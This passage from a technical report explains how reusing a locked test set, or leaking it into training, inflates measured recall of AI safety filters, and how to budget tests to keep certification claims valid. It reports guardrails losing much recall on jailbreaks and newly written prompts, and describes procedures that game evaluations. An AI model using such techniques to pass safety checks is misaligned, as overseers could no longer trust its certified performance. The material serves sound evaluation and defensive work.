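Dwork and colleagues based an experiment on holdout sets on this paradox. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label chosen by a coin flip. The attributes could not predict the label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the examples into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 each.

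The simulated analyst in the experiment is fairly careful. She calculates each attribute's correlation with the label on both the training set and the holdout set. She keeps an attribute only if the two correlations have the same sign and both are larger than one standard deviation of what chance would produce. Of these, she takes the k attributes with the strongest correlations on the training set. Her classifier adds up their values, giving each the sign of its correlation, and uses the sign of the total as its prediction.

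With k = 500, measured accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set. On a fresh set of the same size, accuracy was about 50%, the true figure. Dwork and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times, and the standard deviation was below half a percentage point, so the gap was not due to chance in a single run.

The filtering explains the size of the error. About 5% of irrelevant attributes, or 500 out of 10,000, pass both checks by luck. On the holdout set, each of these is shifted toward the correct label by about 1.5% of its standard deviation. The 500 shifts add up to 7.6, while the random variation in the total has a standard deviation of 22.4. The total therefore favors the correct label about 63% of the time, but only on the data the analyst used to select the attributes.

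Developers usually detect overfitting by looking for a gap between training and holdout accuracy. The analyst had used both sets to choose the attributes, so there was no gap, and she might well have trusted her result. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which averages over several ways of splitting the data, would not have helped either if she had used it to validate the correlations, because she would still have used the same data for both selection and evaluation.

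In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes did have a weak relationship with the label. The following accuracies are rough calculations from the published settings. A classifier using only those 20 attributes would have a true accuracy of about 61%. Adding 480 useless attributes that passed both checks would lower its true accuracy to about 52%, because they mostly add noise. It would also raise the holdout accuracy to about 65%, so an analyst who compared the two classifiers on the holdout set would choose the worse one.

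### How fast the error can grow

How much harm reuse can do depends on how many different classifiers the developers might have ended up testing. For one classifier chosen in advance, the probability that measured accuracy on n examples differs from true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). This is Hoeffding's inequality, and it applies equally to recall if n counts only the positives. For k classifiers chosen in advance, the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

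ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

For k classifiers tested on n examples, the bound on the error grows like √(log k / n), so it rises slowly as classifiers are added. On 1,000 examples, the bound is 4.3 points for one classifier and 7.0 points for all 500 coin-flip classifiers. The bound doesn't cover the majority vote, which was off by 21 points, because the vote was not one of the 500 and nobody could have specified it before seeing the scores.

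To cover adaptive classifiers, the calculation has to include every classifier the developers might have built. Hardt and Recht picture these as a tree with the first classifier at the root. Its score on n examples can take n + 1 values, and each value may lead the developers to a different second classifier, so the root has n + 1 branches, and each of those splits again in the same way. After k rounds the tree contains at most about (n + 1)^k classifiers. Because the tree covers every possible score, it does not depend on which test set the developers have, so the formula for classifiers chosen in advance applies to the whole tree, with (n + 1)^k in place of k. The logarithm of (n + 1)^k is k log(n + 1), so k is no longer inside the logarithm, and the error can be as large as roughly √(k/n), apart from a factor that depends on log n. For 500 rounds on 1,000 examples, the formula gives an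 error of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing about the score.

The majority vote shows that the √(k/n) growth is real, not just the product of a conservative bound. After the inversions, each classifier has an advantage on the test examples proportional to 1/√n. The advantages of k classifiers add up to k/√n, while the random variation in the vote grows only as √k. Dividing the total advantage by this variation gives √(k/n). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, call the difference between the rates for adaptive classifiers and those chosen in advance "an exponential loss in k", since k adaptive classifiers can inflate results as much as exponentially many chosen in advance.

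The number of positives a zero-miss test needs depends on whether the filters are chosen before testing or in response to results. Suppose the company wants at most a 5% risk that any filter with a true recall below 95% passes. If it lists all its filters before the first test, it can divide the 5% among them. If the developers instead learn after each test only whether the latest filter beat the one before, each answer can lead them to build one of two next filters, so the number of filters they might build doubles every round.

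| Filters tested | Positives needed if all are chosen in advance | Positives needed if each depends on earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 90 | 126 |
| 20 | 117 | 329 |
| 100 | 149 | 1,410 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 13,572 |

Hubis and colleagues give similar figures for measuring the accuracy of ten successive models to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. If the models were independent of earlier results, one test set of 38,000 examples would be enough for all ten. If developers see one of five coarse signals after each test, the set needs 108,000 examples. A fresh set for every model would take 380,000 in total. If developers see exact scores instead, the same counting method requires about 700,000 examples, so at that level of caution, ten fresh sets would need fewer examples than one reused set.

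These adaptive figures are for the worst case, in which developers respond to the scores in the most damaging way. Few developers do this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

A safety filter's test set is easier to overfit than one with many classes, because it has only two. Feldman and colleagues show that the number of scores needed to produce a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, so a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object is much harder to overfit.

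They also suggest counting only the hard examples in n, since nobody needs feedback to get the easy ones right. Suppose every version of a filter classifies 900 easy test examples correctly and guesses on 100 hard ones. True accuracy is 95%. The majority-vote procedure now needs only 50 versions to get 71% of the hard examples right, which raises measured accuracy to about 97%. The inflation is two points instead of 21, and it took a tenth as many tests. But it makes the error rate look like 3% instead of 5%, which could decide whether a filter passes.

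### Can a single summary score matter?

A reasonable objection is that developers learn too little from a single summary score for reuse to matter. The people who keep a locked test set may report only that the filter caught 225 of 234 positives. The developers don't learn which nine it missed, and it is hard to see how they could tune the filter to one number.

The objection is correct that learning little from the test set limits how much its results can be inflated. Dwork and colleagues quantify this with a description-length argument. If everything the developers have learned from the test set fits into b bits (b answers to yes-or-no questions), it can have led them to at most 2^b different filters, so the risk of a misleading result is at most 2^b times the risk for a filter chosen without that information. For the zero-miss test of 95% recall, offsetting each bit takes at most 13 or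 14 extra positives.

By that measure, revealing even one exact score increases the number of positives the test needs. A test with 158 positives can return 159 different scores, and developers might build a different second filter in response to each. To keep the risk for the second filter at 5% in the worst case, the zero-miss test needs those 158 positives instead of 59. Real developers would probably do much less harm with one score, but the company can't know how much less.

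The larger problem is that information about the test set accumulates across scores. The majority vote used only whether each of 500 scores was above or below half, and this added 21 points. Selecting among variants needs even less information. In the example of 20 variants and a zero-miss test, the developers learned only which variants passed, yet the risk of a false pass rose from 5% to 63%.

Reporting scores less precisely doesn't necessarily prevent inflated results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove that the majority-vote procedure still works if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples. For 1,000 examples that is about three percentage points, so rounding to whole percentages would not prevent the inflation. They also simulated the procedure on a competition with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public ranking.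 The simulated competitor did not need to know which 4,000. With scores rounded to five decimal places, as the competition host Kaggle did, the public score improved strongly with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

In the worst case, someone could work out every test label from summary scores alone. If they can submit any list of verdicts, they could change one verdict at a time and see whether the score goes up or down, which would reveal n labels in n + 1 submissions. Feldman and colleagues cite an old mathematical result that choosing the submissions more cleverly reduces this to about n/log n. A score on 1,000 examples has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits, so no method that works for every set of labels could need fewer than about 100 scores.

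Showing fewer scores reduces overfitting more than rounding them does, but doesn't prevent it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) tested a public ranking that published a new score only when a submission beat the previous best by some margin. The test used shuffled outcome data, so any relationship between the outcome and the available variables was due to chance. An attacker who tried variables one at a time could still see which one had caused the latest jump in the score. Repeating this produced ten variables, and a model built on them strongly overfitted the public data.

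Blum and Hardt argue that reuse may also sometimes do little damage because developers make limited use of the scores. If developers use the test set only to check whether a new version is well above the previous best, and ignore smaller changes, they learn very little from it, however many versions they test. The weapons company could not rely on this, because its developers might well respond to the difference between seven misses and six.

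## How large the inflation has been in practice

The most damaging ways to reuse a test set, such as the majority vote, take deliberate effort. Researchers can find out how much ordinary reuse inflates results by collecting new examples for a test set that developers have used for years and running the same models on the old and new examples.

### Famous benchmarks after years of reuse

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, is the best-known case of test set reuse. Feldman and colleagues note that researchers have reported hundreds of results on its 50,000 test images, and that tuning for those results probably used the images thousands more times. If reuse had inflated results as much as the worst-case theory allows, ImageNet would have stopped measuring progress long ago.

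In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They followed the original procedures closely and ran existing models on the new images. Scores were generally lower on the new sets, but the models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with the replications.

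Most of the drop probably has a cause other than overfitting from reuse, such as new images that were slightly harder. Overfitting should have lowered the scores of newer models the most, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from, but newer models kept their lead. Another group collected new test images for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found no overfitting.

Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner check. Kaggle scores each submission on two parts of the hidden data, public and private, but shows competitors only the public score until the competition ends. If they overfit to the public part, their scores on the private part will be lower. Both parts usually come from the same data, so a gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in difficulty. That makes it especially reassuring that *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found so little overfitting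 in these competitions.

### Similar models and many classes

Mania and colleagues attribute the small effect of reuse to the similarity of the models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but independent errors. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on another 4.7%. A developer choosing between these models cannot overfit to those images, because every model scores the same on them.

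Similarity between models increases the number that researchers can safely test. For models with the average ImageNet accuracy of 75.6%, the standard calculation allows 257,397 models, chosen in advance, with a 95% probability that all of them score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many. Mania and colleagues also make a stronger assumption, that some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent, which raises the limit to about 100 million.

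In the zero-miss test of 95% recall, testing four times as many filters chosen in advance requires only 27 more positives. If the weapons company's filters were as similar to each other as ImageNet models are, the company would need about 27 fewer positives.

Similarity between models also limits how much the best of several versions can gain by luck. The ImageNet averages imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors. Mania and colleagues also examined an automated search for CIFAR-10 models, which used earlier results to decide what to try next. Its models were about 97% accurate and matched on 97.5% of images, which again implies a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, the best of 20 filters that each have a true recall of 90% would still score a little over 93% on 100 positives.

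The other explanation, from Feldman and colleagues, is that ImageNet has many classes. They tried to overfit to it on purpose, starting from the predictions of a good existing model. Their best attack used only the labels that the model ranked highest for each photograph, and it inflated accuracy by about three points with 5,000 scores. On a two-class set of the same size, the majority vote of coin-flip classifiers would gain about ten points from 5,000 scores, although it starts from 50% accuracy and so has more room to improve. Feldman and colleagues suspect that well-meaning developers are unlikely to carry out such a sophisticated attack by accident.

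### How much of this protection a safety filter has

In the replications, scores fell but the order of the models held. The drop matters for a safety claim, which is about an absolute level of performance. Suppose three versions of the weapons filter have recalls of 98%, 97% and 96% on the old set, and 94%, 93% and 92% on a new one. The ranking is unchanged, so the old set was a good guide to which version to keep, but none of the three reaches 95% on the new set.

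The small number of positives matters too. ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough to measure 250,000 models to within one percentage point. With 234 positives, a single filter with a true recall of 95% has about an even chance of scoring within one point of that figure, even on the first use. Chance differences between versions are larger on a small set, so developers who keep the best version gain more from luck.

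The proofs and simulations behind the argument about classes show that someone can overfit to a two-class test set with far fewer scores than to one with many classes, but not that developers of two-class filters do so in practice. Similarity between models may even protect safety filters better than it protects ImageNet, if successive versions of one filter are more alike than models from different research groups. Mania and colleagues leave open whether models outside image classification are as similar as the ones they studied.

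Patching is the difference that should worry a safety team most. Benchmark researchers mostly compare total scores, whereas filter developers often patch individual misses, and similarity between versions does not limit the inflation that patching causes. The case for this concern rests on reasoning, and the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications provide little evidence about patching.

So a company can reasonably use an old test set to choose between versions of its classifier if their scores differ by more than chance would explain. But the history of ImageNet doesn't show that a measured recall of 97% on the old set still supports a claim of 95%.

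### When the test examples are in the training data

Contamination is a separate problem from adaptive reuse. It happens when the filter or its underlying language model has trained on the test examples, and it can inflate even the first result on a test set. The ImageNet replications don't settle how much it inflates results for language models, which train on huge collections of internet text.

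In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) deliberately leaked test data while training CodeT5+, a small language model for code, to decide whether a piece of software contains a security flaw. The task has two classes and a miss is dangerous, so it resembles a safety filter more closely than ImageNet does. For each of three public datasets, they trained one model without leakage and five with 20% to 100% of the test set added to the training data. They measured performance with F1, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion to the leak.

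A filter with high recall has less to gain from memorising test positives. If it memorises a share s of them and is otherwise unchanged, its measured recall rises from R to R + s(1 − R). With a true recall of 95% and 20% of the positives memorised, the measured recall is 96%. That one-point rise is small, but it matters when the test has a pass mark. In the test with 234 positives and six allowed misses, memorising 47 positives would raise this filter's chance of passing from just under 5% to about 17%.

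Evertz and colleagues also checked whether existing models had memorised one of the datasets, PrimeVul. They gave seven language models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes, and asked them to complete the rest. No model reproduced any item, even approximately. This is encouraging, but a model could have learned which functions are flawed without being able to recite them. In a review of 72 security papers, the same team found data leakage in 57%. Reviewers could also mark leakage as likely without proof, for instance if the test data had been online before a model's training ended. The figure is therefore better evidence of how common the risk is than of how often it inflated a result.

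In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) estimates the effect of exposure to test answers with a randomised experiment. Each of 2,048 invented programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained two copies of each model and showed each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, so for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language.

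These figures show that exposure causes higher scores, but they are a poor estimate of its effect on real benchmarks. Without exposure, the models could only guess and were right about 25% of the time, whereas a real filter catches most positives without any leak. The training data also repeated each private fact 64 times. Yet no model reached 36% accuracy after exposure, so repeated exposure doesn't guarantee a model will use what it has seen.

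In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies, performance jumped to its ceiling. The models had between 34 and 344 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models, and the larger ones gained more from the same number of copies.

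The two experiments gave different results for reworded problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems but kept the same numbers, the gain disappeared. In Singh's experiment, paraphrased tasks showed almost the same gain as the originals, from 3.2 to 10.3 points. A likely reason is that a MATH solution is a long text that a model must reproduce accurately, while Singh's models needed only one short fact that applied to every version of the task. A safety label is also short, so a filter that has learned the label of a leaked request may also classify a paraphrase of it correctly. Good recall on reworded test prompts therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

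### Test questions that base models recite

Leaks also occur outside the laboratory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test example as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in its input.

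| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked (programming) | OpenBookQA questions leaked (science) | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked examples marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

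Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes output test problems in their original order and even reproduced a spelling mistake. This is hard to explain unless the test set was in its training data.

The last column marks every leaked example wrong, which assumes that the model could not have solved any of them unaided. That assumption is surely too harsh, so the drop of 16.6 points is an upper limit on what the detected leaks added to ERNIE's average. The total effect of contamination could still be larger, because the strict matching rule misses paraphrased leaks and examples that the model has learned but does not recite.

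None of the 20 benchmarks tests a safety filter. But developers often build filters on top of language models, and many collections of harmful prompts are public. The base model may already have been trained on those prompts, and removing them from the filter's training data will not undo that. A locked test set that has never left the company avoids this problem.

The same researchers ran two newer models on 89 familiar coding tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers say the drops may reflect overfitting to the benchmark, but the altered tasks could also be harder. Likewise, when a safety classifier scores lower on new prompts, the cause could be overfitting or harder prompts.

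### Guardrail classifiers on new prompts

A guardrail is a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot, as the weapons filter does. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Young tested ten public guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that high benchmark scores may reflect contamination.

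Accuracy exaggerates some of these drops because the two sets have different proportions of harmful prompts. The public set had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set had 135 harmful and ten harmless. A guardrail that rarely flags anything gets most of the harmless prompts right, which helps its accuracy far more on the public set. The published totals are enough to work out approximate recall. The recall ranges for the new prompts allow for every possible result on the ten harmless ones.

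| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall barely changed. Qwen3Guard-8B lost at least 54 points of recall, and WildGuard-7B lost at least 40.

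Contamination could explain these two drops, but Young acknowledges that the experiment cannot prove it and that the change in the kind of prompt could also account for them. Young wrote the new prompts to test whether guardrails could recognise harmful aims in plausible professional settings, while the public prompts stated such aims more openly. The unchanged recall of the two weaker guardrails doesn't show which explanation is right, because they already missed at least half of the harmful public prompts. They may never have learned to recognise the obvious cases that Qwen3Guard catches.

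Other research shows that such a change can cause a large drop by itself. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. On new examples from the datasets used in training, the classifiers had an AUC of 0.997, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When Fomin instead left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the combined AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, scores were 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on this stricter test than in ordinary cross-validation.

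Recall on individual datasets varied much more. On Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, the classifier caught 99.5% of test prompts after training on other Mosscap prompts, but 79.4% when it had seen none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a classifier trained only on the other datasets caught 42.8%. These differences did not require repeated tuning to a test set. The classifiers had learned what malicious prompts look like in some datasets, and what they learned transferred only partly to others.

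A finished guardrail can also perform very differently on different kinds of prompt. Fomin found that Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Replacing the plain requests in a test with jailbreaks would therefore lower LlamaGuard's recall by 68.5 points. That is larger than the drop for Qwen3Guard, so a change in the kind of prompt could explain all of Young's result. We can't tell from the data whether it explains all of the drop or only part.

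*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from a different collection. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the detector is meant to recognise prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that a chatbot processes, and the second collection pairs plain harmful requests with harmless ones. It would be expected to fail on that collection whether or not it had memorised anything. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught 0% of harmful requests.

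### Separating overfitting from a change of population

To separate the causes, the company needs new positives collected from the same sources and labelled by the same rules as the old ones. FDA's advice to report used and unused cases separately follows the same logic. The safest way is to collect one large pool at the start, split it at random and leave one part untouched, so that the two parts differ only by chance. Positives collected later may still be slightly harder or easier, and the company needs a second filter to detect this. An older version of the filter will do if its developers froze it before anyone used the test set and trained it on none of the test examples.

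Suppose the company runs both filters on three sets, with enough positives in each to ignore chance.

| Positives | Current filter | Older, frozen filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, used during development | 97% | 91% |
| New set, collected in the same way | 93% | 90% |
| New kinds of request | 80% | 78% |

The older filter cannot have adapted to the original set, so its drop from 91% to 90% suggests that the new set is about one point harder. The current filter drops by four points, so about three of those come from reuse or contamination, assuming the extra difficulty affects both filters equally. On new kinds of request, the current filter loses a further 13 points and the older one 12, mostly because the population is different. A company that tested only the current filter, and only on the first and third sets, would see a 17-point drop and might blame all of it on overfitting.

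To distinguish contamination from adaptive reuse, the company can remove the test examples and their near copies from the current filter's training data and retrain it by the same method. If recall on the original set falls from 97% to 95% while recall on the new set stays the same, contamination accounts for about two of the three points. This doesn't work if the leak is in a base model that another company trained. In that case, the company can follow the advice of Evertz and colleagues and use test examples from after the model's training data end.

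All of these comparisons need many positives. To detect a fall from 97% to 94% with 80% power, the company would need about 590 positives in each set, even before allowing for chance variation in the older filter's results. With 234 in each set, it would miss a fall of that size slightly more than half the time, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that reuse had done no harm.

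## How a test set can be used again and still support a claim

Ideally, developers would evaluate an evolving algorithm on new and independent test data, according to *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018). For the weapons company, that could mean labelling 234,000 random requests to find 234 positives for every version it tests. Several methods let the company test repeatedly on one set and still claim 95% recall with 95% confidence. They all limit what developers learn from each test, and the less developers learn, the fewer extra positives the set needs.

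### A fixed number of pass-or-fail attempts

Suppose the keepers of the locked set allow up to ten attempts, tell the developers only whether each filter passed, and stop at the first pass. When the developers build their fourth filter, all they know about the test set is that the first three filters failed. A fourth attempt happens only after three failures, so in principle they could have designed the fourth filter before the first test, by assuming the first three would fail. The ten filters are therefore equivalent to a list written in advance, even though the developers respond to every result.

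As with any such list, the company can divide the 5% risk among the filters, so a zero-miss test needs

10 × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.005) / ln(0.95) = 103.3.

Ten attempts therefore need 104 positives instead of 59. Fifty attempts need 135, because each attempt may carry a risk of only 0.1%. Statisticians call this way of dividing the risk the Bonferroni correction.

The calculation changes if testing continues after a pass, for instance because the company wants approval for a series of updates. The number of filters the developers might build then doubles with every result, so ten attempts allow for 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 of them. Dividing the 5% among all of them gives

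n ≥ ln(0.05 / 1,023) / ln(0.95) = 193.5,

so ten attempts now take 194 positives.

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) turns this reasoning into a general method for scientists who want to explore data freely without publishing false discoveries. A scientist sets part of the data aside, uses the rest in any way, and learns only whether each hypothesis passes a test on the part set aside. If each test has a false-positive risk of p, and the scientist stops after s attempts or k passes, the overall risk is at most sᵏ × p. When k is 1, this is the Bonferroni correction. If the weapons company wanted to continue until a second pass, it would need 149 positives for ten attempts by this formula, or 137 if it counted the 55 possible filters directly.

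A stricter test also fails more good filters. The last two columns of this table are for a filter with a true recall of 98%.

| Attempts | Risk allowed per filter | Positives in a zero-miss test | Chance of passing it on one attempt | Positives for 80% power, if some misses are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 30% | 234 |
| 10, stopping at the first pass | 0.5% | 104 | 12% | 450 |
| 50, stopping at the first pass | 0.1% | 135 | 7% | about 620 |
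| 10, continuing after passes | 0.005% | 194 | 2% | about 900 |

A company would want to collect more positives than a zero-miss test requires, so that a good filter usually passes. For a single attempt, such a test needs 234 positives and allows up to six misses. For ten attempts, it needs 450 positives and allows up to 11 misses in each, so ten times as many attempts take less than twice as many positives.

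The zero-miss test would need 1,040 positives across ten fresh sets. Each set needs 104 positives rather than 59 because ten bad filters, each with a 5% chance of passing, would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one undeserved pass. For the same guarantee, fresh sets require ten times as many positives as one reused set. With fresh sets, though, the developers can see every score and read every miss after each test, because they will never test on those positives again.

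Testing on fresh sets also gives a good filter new chances to pass. A filter with 98% recall has a 12% chance of passing the 104-positive test on one set, and a 73% chance of passing at least once on ten independent sets. If the same set is reused and successive versions of the filter all miss the same positives, the chance of passing is still 12% after ten attempts.

The budget has to cover every attempt, including those by other teams that share what they learn. If a company budgeted for ten attempts and adds an eleventh after all ten fail, it exceeds the 5% risk it promised.

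### The cost of revealing more

The keepers of a test set can easily reveal more than pass or fail by accident. The weapons filter must also have a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and the keepers may want to tell developers which half of the test they failed. Developers could then receive three different failure results (recall, false positives or both), which raises the number of possible filters over ten attempts from 10 to 29,524. The zero-miss part of the test then needs 260 positives instead of 104. Giving one answer for both halves needs fewer positives, and developers can investigate the failure on the development set.

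The same counting method gives the number of positives needed for other kinds of feedback. The numbers below are for ten filters, a zero-miss test and an overall risk of 5%.

| What developers learn from each test | Filters they might build | Positives needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 10 | 104 |
| Pass or fail, continuing after passes | 1,023 | 194 |
| Which half failed, stopping at the first pass | 29,524 | 260 |
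| The best recall so far, in whole percentage points from 90% to 100% | 167,960 | 293 |
| The exact number of positives caught | about 10²⁸ | about 1,320 |
| Everything, with a new set for each filter | no limit | 1,040 in total |
| Everything, on the same set | no limit | no number is enough |

In the worst case, reporting exact scores from one reused set requires more positives than ten fresh sets would, so a company that needs both a guarantee and exact scores may as well collect new positives.

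If developers can see which positives a filter missed, no number of positives is enough for a reused test set to support a recall claim. A first filter that flags nothing would miss every positive and so reveal them all to the developers, whose second filter could then memorise them.

The row for the best recall so far resembles the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition rankings. The Ladder reports a new score only if a submission clearly beats the previous best, and otherwise repeats the old one, so most competitors learn only that their submission was not a clear improvement. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, group it with methods that coarsen results to a grid of values. The Ladder suits rankings, where competitors want to know who is ahead, but a company that has to show recall above a fixed level can use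 fewer positives by revealing only whether the filter reached that level.

### Thresholdout

Some developers need a number rather than a verdict, because they want to know whether a change helped. Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, gives them one while concealing most of what the test set shows. Applied to recall, it works like this:

1. The developers submit a filter to a program that holds both the training positives and the locked ones.
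2. The program calculates the filter's recall on each set and the gap between the two figures.
3. It compares the gap with a threshold, such as three percentage points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, the program returns the recall on the training positives. The developers learn only that the two figures roughly agree.
5. If the gap is above it, the program returns the recall on the locked positives with more noise added, and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

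For example, if a filter catches 97% of the training positives and 96% of the locked ones, the program will probably return 97%. If another filter catches 99% of the training positives but only 93% of the locked ones, the program will probably return a figure near 93%, and the company will have used part of its budget to learn that the filter has overfitted.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here it protects the locked positives. If replacing a single positive would hardly change the probability of any answer, developers can't use the answers to tune a filter to particular positives. Dwork and colleagues prove that this protection also applies to anything the developers build from the answers.

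The company could use recall on the development set as the comparison figure, since that figure doesn't have to come from training data. It could also use a one-sided version, which deducts from the budget only when recall on the locked set is lower than the comparison figure.

In the experiment where an ordinary holdout set made useless attributes look predictive, Thresholdout avoided the false result. The proven guarantee needs far more data than that experiment used, as the running example shows. Suppose the company wants answers within four percentage points of the true recall for ten filters, with 95% confidence and a budget of one detected case of overfitting. Write τ for the tolerance of 0.04, m for the ten filters, β for the 5% risk and B for the budget. The theorem sets the noise level at

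σ = τ / (96 ln(4m/β)) = 0.000062,

and its guarantee holds if the number of locked positives is at least the larger of

ln(12m/β) / (τ/8)² = 311,000 and 2B / (σ × τ/8) = 6.4 million.

The first number comes from sampling error alone, because the proof requires the recall measured on the locked set to be within half a point of the true recall. The second is so large because the noise has to be small enough to keep the answers accurate but large enough to mask any single positive, which is possible only if each positive makes up a tiny part of the total. The theorem has an alternative formula that works better for large budgets, but here it gives an even larger number.

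Even with 6.4 million positives, an answer of 97% would establish only that the true recall is above 93%, so the company would need an answer of 99% to claim 95%. The theorem gives a sufficient number of positives, and a smaller set may work well in practice, but the company would then have no proof that the answers are accurate.

Thresholdout was designed for analysts who ask a huge number of questions and seldom overfit. Raising the number of filters from ten to 1,000 increases the requirement only from 6.4 million to 10.8 million. A safety team with a few hundred positives and ten versions to test gains nothing from this slow growth.

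In a 2021 paper, Alexej Gossmann and three colleagues studied how Thresholdout performs on small medical test sets. According to FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, they used five learning algorithms, retrained each one over several rounds, and tested every version on the same relatively small dataset. With ordinary reuse, the measured AUC rose well above the true value. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made the reported values more uncertain. Gossmann had told Diagnostics World News in 2019 that the method uses "randomization in a tricky way" to make the gap between reported and true AUC much narrower.

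Adding noise reduces bias but increases uncertainty, which may suit developers who want to follow their progress but is a poor fit for a test whose pass mark is close to the filter's true recall. In a set of 234 positives, each one changes recall by 0.43 percentage points, so the noise has to be larger than that to conceal whether the filter caught it. If the noise has an average size of one point, it will raise the reported recall by 2.3 points or more in one answer out of twenty. A filter with 98% recall is only three points above the required 95%, and the company has to allow for sampling error as well. Feng and colleagues conclude that methods based on differential privacy need test sets too large for many applications, or very large amounts of noise.

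### Recycling the error allowance

Feng and colleagues, four of whom work for the FDA, looked for a method suited to the small test sets common in medicine. They start with a setup in which a developer proposes a series of modifications to an approved model and learns only whether each one passes, with testing continuing after a pass. The aim is to limit the probability of approving any unacceptable modification in the series.

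Their first simulation shows that hiding the scores is not enough. The data had 100 variables, of which six affected the outcome. The starting model was the best possible one, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer proposed 50 modifications and tested them all on the same 100 cases. Each modification gave weight to an irrelevant variable. Whenever one passed the test, the developer moved the same weight further in the same direction until a change failed.

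Feng and colleagues ran this 400 times with an error allowance of 10%. When they applied the full 10% to every test, without correcting for the number of tests, the procedure approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs, even though the developer never saw a score. By the end, the tests appeared to show that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the procedures that corrected for the possible histories kept the error rate at about 10% or less.

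This result shows that an uncorrected pass-or-fail test can approve a series of changes that steadily make a model worse. The 75% figure is not an estimate of what happens in an ordinary company, because this developer was trying to overfit and began with a model that nobody could improve.

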